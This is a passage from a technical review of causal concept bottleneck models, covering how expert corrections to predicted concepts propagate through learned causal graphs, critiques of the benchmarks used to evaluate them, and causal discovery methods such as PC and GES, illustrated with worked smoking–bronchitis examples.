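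In one example, smoking and bronchitis have mean logits of 0 and −0.2 (probabilities of 0.5 and 0.45), variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.3. If a correction raises the corrected concept's logit by 1.96, correcting smoking moves the mean logit of bronchitis to −0.2 + 0.3 × 1.96 = 0.39, a probability of 0.60. Correcting bronchitis moves the mean logit of smoking to 0.3 × 1.96 = 0.59, a probability of 0.64. This is close to the exact answer of 0.67, although the model has no arrow between the two concepts.

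The doctor marks the concept as true but doesn't give a logit, so the model needs a rule for choosing the logit η′. *Concept Bottleneck Models* sets it to the 95th percentile of the training logits if the concept is true and the 5th percentile if it is false. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes the need for such rules to the architecture, which has a path from the internal representation to the concept but no path back.

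In a stochastic CBM, setting a corrected concept's logit to a percentile can shift the other concepts in the wrong direction. If the 95th percentile is 2 and the network already gave "smoker" a logit of 3, confirming that the patient smokes lowers that logit by 1 and makes bronchitis less likely. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore require the new logit to lie on the correct side of the prediction and inside a confidence region around it, and they choose the point within these limits that makes the true values most likely. For one concept with variance 1 and a 95% region, the shift is the 1.96 used above.

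To predict the label, the model fixes the corrected concepts at 0 or 1, draws values for the others from their updated logits, and averages the predictions. It can use a separate covariance matrix for each image or a single matrix for the whole data set, which people can inspect. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds residuals, which are variables that carry information missing from the concepts. Correcting a concept also updates the residuals through the same covariance.

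Correcting one concept can give evidence about another even when neither causes the other. In an example from Vandenhirtz and colleagues, a user corrects a yellow warbler's primary colour to yellow, which should make a yellow crown more likely. The primary colour doesn't cause the crown's colour, but both depend on the species. De Felice and colleagues object that stochastic CBMs change concepts because of spurious correlations, whereas C2BM changes only those that are causally related. For corrections, this objection goes too far, whether it is applied to stochastic CBMs or to other models that learn links between concepts without giving them a causal direction. It does apply to correlations that held in training but fail in use, such as the one between colour and parity in the digit images. Stochastic CBMs also link concepts through a covariance matrix, which has no direction, so they cannot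 distinguish finding that a patient has bronchitis from causing it.

### Two kinds of correction in CREAM

CREAM offers a choice. A standard correction changes only the label. A propagating correction also changes other concepts, by way of the embeddings.

The network converts the corrected value into a logit, computes the embedding that would produce that logit, and then runs forward again from the new embedding. Suppose the logit of smoking equals z_S, the logit of bronchitis is 0.2 z_S + z_B − 0.2, and the embeddings z_S and z_B both start at 0. Correcting smoking to 0.95 requires z_S = 2.94. The logit of bronchitis becomes 0.2 × 2.94 − 0.2 = 0.39, so its probability rises from 0.45 to 0.60. For deeper graphs, Kalampalikis and colleagues repeat the backward and forward passes.

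Whether a correction propagates matters most for concepts that don't directly affect the label, such as "clothes" in the clothing data. A standard correction to "clothes" doesn't change the prediction, but one that propagates can change "tops" and, through it, the label.

Working backwards is possible only under certain conditions:

- Each embedding must be a single number, so that the layer has as many inputs as concepts.
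- Concepts cannot be strictly 0 or 1, because many different logits round to the same value.
- A corrected value must stay below 1, since a probability of exactly 1 has an infinite logit.

In a group of exclusive concepts, switching one off can also require a negative embedding, which the network cannot produce if its activation function outputs only zero or positive numbers. Kalampalikis and colleagues then set the embedding to zero, so the concept doesn't quite reach the value the user asked for. They show the inversion for a top-level concept, whose logit depends on one embedding. The logit for bronchitis depends on both z_S and z_B, so many pairs of embeddings could produce a corrected value. If the network keeps z_S fixed and solves for z_B, the value for smoking doesn't change, as in a do-intervention.

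### Compiling the graph into a circuit

The models described so far learn how one concept affects another as part of a neural network. Chen and Zhao's causal neural probabilistic circuit (CNPC) stores this knowledge in a separate module. A neural network predicts each concept from the image, and a circuit that does not take the image as input stores the probabilities of the causal graph.

The circuit is a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications. For the chain, it evaluates

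f = Σ_s P(s) λ_s Σ_b P(b | s) λ_b Σ_d P(d | b) λ_d

Each λ corresponds to one value of one variable. It is 1 if that value is compatible with the question and 0 if it isn't. To find P(B = 1), we set the λ for "no bronchitis" to 0 and leave the others at 1. The innermost sum is then 1, and the rest gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. Setting the λ for "non-smoker" to 0 as well gives 0.30. The probability that someone with bronchitis smokes is therefore 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67, so conditioning takes two passes through the circuit.

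To compute do(B = 1), we replace every entry P(b | s) with 1 and set "no bronchitis" to 0. Smokers and non-smokers now contribute 0.5 each, so smoking keeps its original probability. Replacing the entries has the same effect as cutting the arrow from S to B.

The probabilities are maximum-likelihood estimates from labelled data. After compilation, the time to answer each question grows in proportion to the size of the circuit, but the circuit can become exponentially large for densely connected graphs. Chen and Zhao prefer the circuit to the trained equations of C2BM and Causal CGM because its answers follow the graph by construction.

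### Why the exact answer is out of reach

Chen and Zhao want the distribution of the label for a given image after someone sets a concept to its true value. With V for the concepts other than the label, they write it as

P^do(Y | x) = Σ_v P(Y | v) · P^do(v | x)

The circuit computes the first factor. Neither module computes the second, which combines an intervention with evidence from a specific image. Bayes' rule expresses it in terms of P^do(v), which the circuit can compute, and P^do(x | v), the probability of that exact image given the concepts after the intervention.

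If the concepts are the only direct causes of the image, an intervention on them leaves P(x | v) unchanged, and

P^do(v | x) ∝ [P^do(v) / P(v)] · P(v | x)

The ratio shows how a do-intervention differs from conditioning. After do(B = 1), it equals 1/P(B | S), which is 1/0.6 for a smoker and 1/0.3 for a non-smoker. With an uninformative x-ray, the joint probability of bronchitis and smoking is 0.30, and that of bronchitis and not smoking is 0.15. Multiplying each by its ratio makes both 0.5, which removes the evidence about smoking that conditioning would have kept.

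In general, however, an image has causes that aren't among the concepts. Some concepts may even depend on the image, for instance when annotators assign labels by looking at it. The model would then need P^do(x | v) itself, which means learning how images would change under interventions. Chen and Zhao point out that image generators such as diffusion models can produce samples but don't provide the probabilities of those samples, and that there are no images from the intervened world to train on.

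The two modules are not enough even for the simple case, because P(v | x) has to be the true joint distribution and the network predicts each concept separately. If the doctor corrects smoking, the ratio is the same whether or not the patient has bronchitis. Multiplying it by separate predictions would therefore leave the prediction for bronchitis unchanged, as in a flat bottleneck.

### A product of two experts

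CNPC approximates the missing factor by combining two distributions. One is the network's prediction with the corrected concept fixed at its true value, P_net(v | x), which uses the image but does not propagate the correction. The other is the circuit's P^do(v), which propagates the correction but ignores the image. Their weighted geometric mean is a "product of experts":

P̃(v | x) = P_net(v | x)^(1−α) · P^do(v)^α / Z

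The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At α = 0, the model becomes a neural probabilistic circuit (NPC), which doesn't propagate corrections.

Suppose the x-ray shows fairly clear airways, so that the network gives bronchitis a probability of 0.2, and the doctor then confirms that the patient smokes. The circuit gives 0.6. The result depends on α:

| α | P(B) | P(D) |
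|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

If the appearance of the x-ray depends only on bronchitis, the right α can be calculated. The x-ray lowered the probability of bronchitis from 0.45 to 0.2, which divides the odds by about 3.3. Dividing a smoker's odds of 1.5 by the same factor gives a probability of 0.31, so the right α for this patient is about one third. For a smoker whose x-ray is uninformative, the network would output the base rate of 0.45, but the right probability is 0.60. The same α gives 0.50 because the formula treats the base rate as if it were evidence from the image, so no single α is right for both patients.

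Chen and Zhao nevertheless use one α for all images in a test. They choose it using validation data when the test images resemble the training images, and fix it at 0.9 for altered images, where CNPC's measured gains were largest. They suggest adjusting α to each image in future work.

The formula can also move the probabilities of a concept's causes in the wrong direction. Suppose the network gives smoking a probability of 0.9 and the doctor corrects bronchitis to true. In the circuit, do(B = 1) leaves smoking at its base rate of 0.5, so combining the two probabilities with α = 0.5 lowers smoking from 0.9 to 0.75. Conditioning on bronchitis would instead raise it to 0.95, if the x-ray provides no information about bronchitis beyond what smoking explains. Correcting the causes first avoids this problem for them, but unrelated concepts that haven't been corrected also drift towards their base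 rates.

### What the error bound guarantees

Chen and Zhao prove an upper limit on CNPC's average error after a correction. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The limit has three parts:

error ≤ (1 − α) · E_net + α · E_graph + E_label

E_net is the divergence of the network's prediction from the true distribution of the concepts after the intervention, given the image. E_graph is the divergence of the circuit's distribution from that same true distribution. E_label is the circuit's error in predicting the label from the true concepts. NPC's limit is E_net + E_label. CNPC therefore has the lower limit whenever E_graph is smaller than E_net.

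The setting assumes that the concepts contain all the information in the image about the label, that the structure of the causal graph is available, that the variables in the graph have no hidden common causes, and that the label does not cause any concept. The last assumption rules out predicting bronchitis from concepts that include breathlessness, because bronchitis causes breathlessness.

In their introduction, Chen and Zhao say that under certain conditions CNPC matches the true distribution more closely than NPC. The result doesn't quite establish this, because it compares upper limits on the error, and a smaller limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error. A larger limit can also accompany a smaller error, as it does for the patient with clear airways. Her true probability of bronchitis is 0.31, so E_net is 0.036 for the network's 0.2 and E_graph is 0.17 for the circuit's 0.6. With α =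 0.3, the part of the limit that concerns the concepts rises from 0.036 to 0.075, but the combined prediction of 0.30 has a divergence below 0.001. The limit leaves out log Z, which is never positive and in this case cancels nearly all of the rest.

E_graph also stays above zero when the graph and all its probabilities are perfect, because the circuit does not use the image. Its minimum is the amount of information that the image carries about the concepts after the intervention. The condition for a lower limit is therefore harder to meet the more information the images carry about the concepts and the better the network extracts that information.

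## How much propagated corrections improve predictions

A correction can improve the predictions of the uncorrected concepts, the prediction of the label, or both. The chain S → B → D shows why the two gains can differ. Suppose the x-ray is uninformative and the network guesses the more likely value of each variable. The table shows how often it guesses correctly.

| | Bronchitis | Breathlessness |
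|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55% | 58.5% |
| Smoking corrected, flat network | 55% | 58.5% |
| Smoking corrected and propagated | 65% | 60.5% |
| Bronchitis corrected, either network | – | 85.5% |

Propagating a correction of smoking improves predictions of bronchitis by ten points but predictions of breathlessness, the label, by only two. Correcting bronchitis improves predictions of breathlessness by 27 points, and does so in a flat network too, because bronchitis affects breathlessness directly. Propagation should therefore help most with concepts in the middle of the graph, and help the label mainly when the corrected concept is far from it.

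Three groups have measured these gains, with quite different set-ups.

| | Causal CGM | C2BM | CNPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Faces, CIFAR-10, simple shapes, a four-variable synthetic set | Five sampled networks, digits, faces, birds, chest x-rays | Two sampled networks, pairs of digits (plain and coloured), faces |
| Inputs | Perturbed to cause errors | Unaltered | Unaltered, rotated, attacked or recoloured |
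| Order of corrections | Most descendants first; for flat models, worst-predicted first | By depth in the graph, for all models | By depth in the graph, for all models |
| Compared with | CBM, CEM | CBM, CEM, stochastic CBM | CBM, CEM, stochastic CBM, C2BM, NPC |
| Scored on | Nodes not yet corrected | Nodes downstream of the corrections | The label, and all concepts |

### Gains on concepts and gains on the label

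Dominici and colleagues report that seven corrections on CelebA raised Causal CGM's accuracy on the remaining nodes by about 15 percentage points. They write that the flat models achieved a similar gain only after all the concepts had been corrected. For concepts alone, they report a gain of up to about 25 points.

The plots support the reported gain for all remaining nodes better than the reported gain of 25 points for concepts alone. The axis for all remaining nodes has a mark every five points, the last at 10, so the curve could end just short of 15. The axis for concepts alone has a mark every two points, and the last is also at 10, so a gain of 25 points would lie far outside the plot.

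Averaging the results over the uncorrected nodes also puts the flat models at a disadvantage. CelebA has twelve nodes in this test, eleven concepts and the label. After seven corrections, four concepts and the label remain. Those four concepts cannot change in a flat model, so if the label improved by 15 points, the average improvement over the five nodes would be only 3. After eleven corrections, only the label remains, and the same improvement would give an average of 15. Some of the flat models' late rise therefore comes from the averaging.

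On the label alone, Causal CGM gained about as much from three or four corrections as the CEM did from ten and the CBM from eleven. The label is gender, which depends only on lipstick and heavy makeup in the rules that Dominici and colleagues extracted, so no other correction can affect it once those two are right. A flat model might also gain most from these two concepts, but it received corrections to its worst-predicted concepts first, and lipstick could come late if the model already predicts it well.

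The results on the other data sets are mixed. On the four-variable set, propagation made less difference because there are few variables to propagate to. On CIFAR-10, Causal CGM was ahead after a few corrections but behind the flat CBM once every concept had been corrected. Dominici and colleagues attribute this partly to the perturbation, which sometimes produced embeddings unlike any seen in training. Correcting a concept in Causal CGM selects its "present" or "absent" vector, and if the perturbation has distorted both vectors, even the right choice gives the next node a bad input. The CBM passes on a plain number, so a correction removes the error completely.

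The reward for responsiveness in Causal CGM's training might also have inflated its gains, so the group tested the model without that reward. On the simple shapes, switching a concept on or off moved the other predictions by 17.5 points on average with the reward and 6.9 without it. On faces, the averages for the learned graph were 2.2 with the reward and 2.9 without it, compared with 0.5 for the CBM. So the reward explains much of the model's responsiveness on shapes but not on faces.

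De Felice and colleagues separated the two kinds of gain more clearly. They corrected concepts level by level from the top of the graph, choosing at random within each level, and measured accuracy on everything downstream. C2BM improved more with fewer corrections than the other models. When they split the score, only C2BM had an advantage on intermediate concepts. When they corrected one concept at a time and measured only the effect on the label, C2BM responded to the same key concepts as the flat models, and its gains were consistent with theirs.

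De Felice and colleagues present this as reassurance that the graph does not weaken the effect of a correction. The result also limits the case for the graph, because someone who can make only one correction and cares only about the label may do about as well with a flat model. The graph helps people who read the intermediate concepts, such as a doctor who wants to know whether a patient has bronchitis as well as whether he is likely to be breathless.

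The stochastic CBM showed no comparable gain on concepts, which is surprising because it also updates other concepts after a correction. De Felice and colleagues used the version with one covariance matrix for the whole data set, so the links between concepts could not adapt to the input. Their score also leaves out concepts upstream of a correction, which a stochastic CBM, unlike C2BM, can improve.

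### What the benchmarks build in

Five of C2BM's nine data sets contain no images. De Felice and colleagues sampled 10,000 cases from each of five published probabilistic networks, which cover lung disease, cell signalling, car insurance, patient monitoring and hailstorms. These networks supply concept values but no input for a perception network, so the researchers compressed each case's concept values into a list of 32 to 128 numbers, mixed these half and half with random noise, and used the result as the input.

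This lets the researchers check the model against the true graph, but it also makes the test unusually favorable to propagation. The data follow the graph exactly, with no causes outside it, and the noise is unrelated to any concept. When the noise obscures bronchitis, whether the patient smokes is the kind of extra evidence needed. With an actual x-ray, the network could get several concepts wrong at once, for instance if the patient moved, and the graph doesn't represent errors of that kind.

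The image data sets also have some built-in structure. De Felice and colleagues added concepts such as "camouflage" and "hunting ability" to the bird data set, calculated from the existing attributes by logical rules. For example, a bird has camouflage if its tail or back is spotted, striped or multi-coloured. Correcting those attributes determines the value of "camouflage" by definition, so a model that has learned the rule is bound to predict it better.

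The chest x-rays came without concept labels. GPT-4o proposed the concepts, and a second model, trained to match x-rays with text, labeled each image as showing them or not. A correction on this data set therefore replaces one network's output with another's, and a radiologist might disagree with both.

For data without a known graph, De Felice and colleagues take the order of corrections from the graph that C2BM's own pipeline produced. That graph determines which concepts are corrected first and which nodes count as downstream, even when the model being tested is a rival to C2BM. A gain on such data shows that one concept helps to predict another, but correlated concepts can do this whichever way the arrow between them points.

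### When the images change

Corrections matter most when perception fails. Chen and Zhao tested this by training CNPC and five other models on ordinary images and then altering the test images.

On unaltered data, the models had similar accuracy, and all improved with more corrections. CNPC was slightly ahead on the lung-disease and cell-signalling networks, whose inputs were again noisy encodings of the concepts, and C2BM was slightly ahead on faces. CNPC had the highest accuracy at every number of corrections only on pairs of handwritten digits, where the task is to add the two digits.

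Turning the images upside down reduced average concept accuracy from over 92% to below 20% for digits, and from over 85% to about 50% for faces. On these images, CNPC beat the second-best model by 23% (presumably percentage points, as for the next figure) on digits after one correction, and by 24% on faces after two.

Two other alterations had similar results. In one, an attacker made tiny changes to the pixels to mislead the network. CNPC had relatively low accuracy before corrections but overtook the other models as soon as corrections began. This comparison omits the stochastic CBM because the attack cannot be computed for it. In the other, each digit had its own colour in the training images, and the test images reversed the pairing. Concept accuracy fell below 40% for every model, and CNPC again outperformed the others after corrections.

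Much of the lead comes from the digit data, which Chen and Zhao generated so that the second digit is one more than the first in 80% of cases, with 9 followed by 0. Someone who knows this rule and the first digit can give the right sum 80% of the time without looking at the picture. A flat model given the first digit still has to recognize the second from an upside-down image. Ordinary pairs of digits have no such rule, so the test measures how well a model can exploit a strong dependence but not how common such dependences are.

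The face task also favors models that capture which concepts tend to occur together. Each of its 32 classes is a combination of five binary attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and a prediction is correct only if all five attributes are correct. If errors were independent, 85% accuracy on each attribute would give only 44% accuracy on the class, and 50% accuracy on each with two attributes corrected would give 12.5%. A model that can infer high cheekbones from a smile has an advantage that it would not have if the label depended mainly on one attribute.

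The cleanest evidence for propagation comes from varying α, the weight on the causal circuit, because everything else in the model stays the same. On unaltered digits and faces, accuracy was highest at α = 0.3 and lower at zero, where CNPC does not propagate corrections, even though the perception network was almost perfect in these tests. On the attacked images, the best values were between 0.7 and 0.9. On the rotated images, accuracy rose until α = 1, so the model did best when it used only the corrections and the graph, not the image. The large gains under rotation therefore measure how much the graph can recover when perception contributes nothing useful.

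### Corrections that reveal part of the answer

The highest accuracy after corrections is on a much larger data set, ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. *Neural Causal Graph for Interpretable and Intervenable Classification* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its model classifies nearly 95% of ImageNet photographs correctly when it receives corrections at test time. The model's concepts are 1,357 terms that stand above those classes in WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific.

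The network gives each concept a score from the image and adds the scores of its parents, each multiplied by a weight. Wang and colleagues estimate these weights as average causal effects by comparing pairs of images that differ only in whether the parent concept is present.

They also train the network with simulated corrections. In each training step they randomly select general concepts at a rate of 15%, disconnect them from their parents, and fix their scores at 5 if they are true (a probability of 0.993) and −5 if they are false (0.007). The network thus learns to predict the class from a mixture of its own predictions and correct values. De Felice and colleagues similarly replaced a quarter of the concept values at random during training. Chen and Zhao trained their copy of C2BM this way at a rate of 80%, but did not do so for CNPC. Differences between models after corrections can therefore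 come from the training as well as from the graph.

The problem with the 95% is that Wang and colleagues derive the true concept values from the correct class, by looking up everything above it in WordNet, rather than having people mark which general terms apply to each photograph. A correction therefore reveals part of the answer. If five of the 1,000 classes are finches, for example, confirming "finch" rules out the other 995. An ordinary classifier could use this hint equally well by choosing only among the remaining five, so the 95% should be compared with the accuracy of such a classifier given the same hints.

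Learning that a patient smokes is different, because it makes bronchitis more likely without ruling anything out. Most links in WordNet show what kind of thing something is. A finch is a bird by definition, and being a bird does not cause it to be a finch.

### Which concept to correct first

A user with time for only one or two corrections can start at the top of the graph, where a correction reaches the most descendants. Chen and Zhao describe this order as a heuristic and do not claim that it is the best.

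In the chain, correcting bronchitis improves predictions more than correcting smoking does. Correcting smoking raises accuracy on the other two variables by an average of 6 points. Correcting bronchitis raises it by an average of 13.5 points, even in a model that recomputes only descendants and so leaves its prediction for smoking unchanged. In a model that conditions on the correction, accuracy on smoking also rises by 15 points, which brings the average to 21.

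If the arrows stay the same but 95% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have bronchitis, correcting smoking gains 45 points on bronchitis and 26.5 on breathlessness, an average of about 36. Correcting bronchitis gains 30 points on breathlessness. It gains nothing on smoking if the model recomputes only descendants, so the average is 15. Smoking is now the better concept to correct first, even though the graph is the same. A graph shows which concepts a correction can affect, but it does not rank the corrections for a user who can make only a fixed number of them.

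Chen and Zhao make the same point in general terms: the best set of corrections probably depends on the causal mechanisms as well as on the arrows. They note that a large gain may come from correcting a direct cause of the label that nearly determines it. Three other things matter that no causal graph contains:

- How unsure the network is about this particular case. If the x-ray already gives bronchitis a probability of 0.99, confirming it changes almost nothing.
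- What the correction costs. Asking a patient whether he smokes takes seconds, while confirming bronchitis may take an examination.
- Whether the user wants the label or the concepts to be right.

Studies of flat models have compared rules for choosing which concepts to correct, such as starting with the most uncertain. According to Chen and Zhao's survey, no rule was always best. Correcting a group of mutually exclusive concepts together could save effort, since a user who says that a tail is red has also said that it is not blue. Other researchers train a separate policy to pick the next concept for each case. Such a policy could use a concept graph to predict how far each correction would spread.

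### Mistaken corrections and real users

In the experiments on Causal CGM, C2BM and CNPC, a program copied the corrections from the data set's labels, so they were always right by the standard used to score the model. Many corrections changed little because the network had already predicted those concepts correctly. A person correcting the model would sometimes be wrong, and would have to decide which predictions to check.

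A mistaken correction does more damage when the network propagates it. Suppose the doctor marks a non-smoker as a smoker and the x-ray is uninformative. The flat network leaves the other two values unchanged. The propagating network raises bronchitis to 0.60 and breathlessness to 0.52, when the right values for a non-smoker are 0.30 and 0.31. The doctor sees three wrong values that are consistent with one another, which may make the original mistake harder to notice.

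Propagation can still be worthwhile if mistakes are rare. If the doctor is wrong about smoking in a fraction e of cases, the network predicts bronchitis correctly with probability 0.65 − 0.3e. This exceeds the flat network's 55% as long as she is wrong less than a third of the time. The margin would be narrower if the x-ray already showed clearly whether the patient has bronchitis, since her answer would add less.

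A model could also allow for the chance that the doctor is wrong. If her answers about smoking are right 90% of the time, her report should raise the probability of smoking to 0.9 rather than 1, and that of bronchitis to 0.57 rather than 0.60. Chen and Zhao use only fixed values, but their equations also work with probabilities, and they regard using probabilities as a natural extension.

The setting that gave CNPC its largest gains would also make it vulnerable to users' mistakes. For example, when shown an upside-down 7 and 8, the network might give the 8 a probability of 0.99, since an 8 looks the same either way up. If a user then misreads the 7 and enters a 3, the circuit gives a probability of 0.8 to the next digit being a 4. At α = 0.9, the value Chen and Zhao use for altered images, the combined prediction gives the 4 a probability of 0.72 and the 8 a probability of 0.06. At α = 0.3,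 the 8 would keep a probability of 0.91.

Tests with real users would need to measure not only accuracy after a given number of corrections, but also how often people enter wrong values, how long each correction takes, and whether people notice when one of their own mistakes has spread. De Felice and colleagues describe their procedure as simulating human intervention. It shows how much a model's predictions could improve with corrections from a person who is never wrong, but it cannot show whether a doctor with a propagating model makes better decisions than a doctor with a flat model.

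## Learning the graph from concept labels

A team that has concept labels but no graph can get one in two ways. It can run a causal discovery algorithm on the label table, which has one row per patient or photograph and one column per concept, and then give the finished graph to the network, as De Felice and colleagues do for C2BM. This method uses no images and aims to find a graph of the world that produced the labels. Alternatively, the network can learn the graph while it learns to predict, as in Causal CGM. The resulting graph describes the network.

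### Removing edges by testing for independence

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, begins with an undirected edge between every two concepts. It removes an edge if the two concepts are independent, either in the whole table or among rows that agree on some other concepts. For the chain S → B → D, it works like this:

1. Compare the concepts two at a time. In the example, 52% of smokers and 31% of non-smokers are breathless, so the edge between S and D stays for now. The other two edges stay as well.
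2. Repeat the comparison with a third concept held fixed. Among people with bronchitis, 80% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers are breathless. Among people without it, the figure is 10% for both. PC therefore removes the edge between S and D and records that B separated them.
3. Look for directions in what remains, S – B – D. If both arrows pointed into B, then S and D would be independent in the whole table and dependent once B is fixed. The tests showed the opposite, which rules out that arrangement.

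In a real table the percentages almost never match exactly, so PC uses a statistical test. De Felice and colleagues used a chi-squared test at the 5% level. The number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of concepts. *A Visual Analytics Approach for Exploratory Causal Analysis* (2020) gives this as the reason PC does not scale to large data sets.

PC also needs the no-cancellation assumption, which is that two concepts are independent only when the graph implies it. A drug that damages the airways but also eases breathing could break this assumption. If the two effects were equally strong, breathlessness would be equally common with and without the drug, and PC would remove an edge that belongs in the graph. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2024) notes that FCI, a relative of PC designed for data with hidden variables, usually depends on the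 same assumption.

### Arrows that observation leaves open

Three arrangements of S – B – D survive the tests: the original chain, the reversed chain, and a fork in which bronchitis causes both smoking and breathlessness. Each can produce exactly the same table:

P(S, B, D) = P(S) · P(B | S) · P(D | B)

P(S, B, D) = P(D) · P(B | D) · P(S | B)

P(S, B, D) = P(B) · P(S | B) · P(D | B)

For a breathless smoker with bronchitis, the first formula gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24. The second gives 0.415 × 0.87 × 0.67 and the third gives 0.45 × 0.67 × 0.8, which both round to 0.24. The three formulas also agree on the other seven combinations. The three graphs therefore form a Markov equivalence class, so a discovery algorithm leaves both edges undirected.

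A fourth concept can settle which way the arrows point. Suppose the table also records whether each patient lives with polluted air, which causes bronchitis and is unrelated to smoking. Pollution and smoking are then independent in the whole table but dependent among people with bronchitis, because a bronchitis patient who doesn't smoke is more likely to have become ill from polluted air. This pattern arises only if smoking and pollution both have arrows pointing into bronchitis, a structure called a collider. The arrow between bronchitis and breathlessness must then point to breathlessness, since the tests have already ruled out a collider between smoking and breathlessness. The choice of concepts therefore affects which arrows the data can reveal, even between concepts already in the table.

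Without a collider, the direction has to come from elsewhere. *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) mentions two other sources, experimental data and assumptions about the form of the probability distribution.

### Adding edges by score

Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) starts with no edges. It gives each candidate graph a score that rises with how well the graph fits the table and falls with the number of probabilities the graph needs. At each step it adds the edge that raises the score most. When no addition helps, it removes edges for as long as removals raise the score. Removals can help because an edge that was useful early may become unnecessary once the search has added others.

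A common score is the Bayesian information criterion, which takes the logarithm of the table's probability under the graph and subtracts half the logarithm of the number of rows for each probability the graph requires. With 1,000 patients from the chain, the expected gains from a first edge are about 271 points for B – D, 43 for S – B and 19 for S – D. GES adds B – D and then S – B. Adding S – D would barely improve the fit, because smoking adds no information about breathlessness once bronchitis is known, and the penalty for two extra probabilities would be about 7 points. The search therefore stops at S – B – D. GES moves between equivalence classes, so it leaves the edges undirected, as PC does. De Felice and colleagues use a different score that also balances fit against complexity.

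PC and GES perform poorly when most concepts are connected. *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (2023) reports that both were consistently worse than random on densely connected graphs of 20 variables, although significantly better than random on small, sparse ones. Concept sets often have more than 20 concepts, and the bird data have 112.

### Errors on five known networks

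De Felice and colleagues tested discovery on the five published networks from which they had sampled 10,000 cases each. Because the true graphs are known, they could count the errors, which include missing edges, extra edges, reversed arrows and edges left undirected. The last column shows the errors in the graph of a flat bottleneck.

| Network | Variables | True edges | GES errors | PC errors | Flat graph errors |
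|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Sachs (cell signalling) | 11 | 17 | 17 | 10 | 23 |
| Insurance (car insurance) | 27 | 52 | 19 | 26 | 74 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 37 | 46 | 13 | 13 | 78 |
| Hailfinder (hailstorms) | 56 | 66 | 22 | 45 | 117 |

A plain count treats all errors alike, so De Felice and colleagues also use a custom distance with a different penalty for each kind:

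| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| An arrow where there should be none | 1 |
| An undirected edge where there should be none | 1/2 |
| A reversed arrow | 1/3 |
| A missing arrow | 1/4 |
| A true arrow left undirected | 1/5 |

They argue that an added edge is riskier than a missing one because it can bring a spurious correlation into the model, while a missing edge mainly reduces accuracy. GES scores 0.65 on Asia, 3.4 on Sachs, 6.4 on Insurance, 5.4 on Alarm and 11 on Hailfinder.

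On Sachs, GES's seventeen errors can add up to 3.4 only if each has the smallest penalty, 1/5, so GES found all seventeen edges and directed none of them. This is the best possible result from observational data, because whenever two proteins in that network affect a third, they are also linked to each other, so no collider reveals a direction. PC made ten errors, but it can direct an edge here only after a mistaken test has removed another one, so it got any correct arrows by luck.

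On Asia, a score of 0.65 is consistent with one missing edge and two undirected ones. De Felice and colleagues identify the missing edge as the one from "been in Asia" to tuberculosis. Only 1% of patients in the network have been to Asia and 5% of those have tuberculosis, so 10,000 cases contain about five patients with both. The undirected edges are probably those from smoking to bronchitis and to lung cancer, since the data don't determine the direction of either. On Hailfinder, the 22 errors have an average penalty of 0.5, which is higher than the penalty for a reversed edge, so GES must have added edges that don't exist.

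The distance penalizes missing arrows only lightly. A graph with no edges would score 2 on Asia, where PC scored 2.4, and 16.5 on Hailfinder. The flat graph scores 6.5 on Asia, and 5 of those points come from five false arrows into breathlessness. But a missing arrow matters more in a concept graph, because a correction cannot travel along it.

The number of cases also affects accuracy. In tests where a language model reviewed the edges that GES had left undirected, increasing the number of cases from 100 to 10,000 reduced the errors from 47 to 18 on Insurance and from 56 to 22 on Hailfinder. Even the smallest of these tables had a column for every variable in the true graph, and every label was correct.

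### Learning the graph during training

Causal CGM needs no separate discovery step, because training adjusts the weight a_ij of each possible arrow from concept j to concept i. Dominici and colleagues set the starting weight to the conditional entropy

a_ij = −Σ p(v_i, v_j) log p(v_i | v_j)

where the sum runs over the values of both concepts. This is the average uncertainty about v_i that remains when v_j is known. In bits, where a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1, the starting weights for the chain are:

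| Arrow | Weight | Reverse arrow | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| S → B | 0.926 | B → S | 0.933 |
| B → D | 0.583 | D → B | 0.597 |
| S → D | 0.946 | D → S | 0.967 |

As written, the formula gives the largest weights to S and D, the pair with the weakest connection. If one concept completely determined another, the arrow between them would start with a weight of zero. Unless the code inverts the entropy, training has to undo this ordering.

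Dominici and colleagues chose conditional entropy because it treats the two directions differently. However, the difference between the two weights depends only on how evenly each column is split between true and false. If 10% of people smoked instead of 50%, and smoking had the same effect on bronchitis, S → B would start at 0.89 and B → S at 0.44, reversing the order of the two weights.

Two further devices shape the graph. A sparsity threshold γ, which starts at 0.1 and is itself learned, sets every weight below it to zero. An acyclicity penalty discourages loops:

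L(A) = Tr[(I + (β/k) A ∘ A)^k] − k

Here A is the matrix of weights, k is the number of concepts including the label, I is the identity matrix, and β is a constant. A ∘ A squares each weight so that positive and negative weights cannot cancel. Raising the matrix to the power k combines arrows into paths. The trace, Tr, sums the diagonal entries, which correspond to paths that return to their starting point. If there are no loops, the trace equals k and the penalty is zero.

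Suppose the only loop in the three-node example consists of B → D with weight 0.8 and D → B with weight 0.5. With β = 1, the penalty is 2 × 0.64 × 0.25 / 3 = 0.107. Reducing the weaker weight to 0.1 lowers the penalty to 0.004. Training reduces the penalty fastest by shrinking the weaker arrow, so the arrow that is stronger at that point tends to remain. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the arrows run from cause to effect, since S → B → D and D → B → S both have a penalty of zero.

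The rest of the training objective doesn't favor true causes either. It rewards accurate predictions, and an effect can predict its cause as well as a cause predicts its effect. The learned arrows also depend on the vectors computed from the image, because an arrow into a concept improves predictions little if the image already shows that concept clearly. The graph therefore describes how the model makes inferences, rather than what causes what in the world. Dominici and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that if the world is biased, a model may do better to depart from it.

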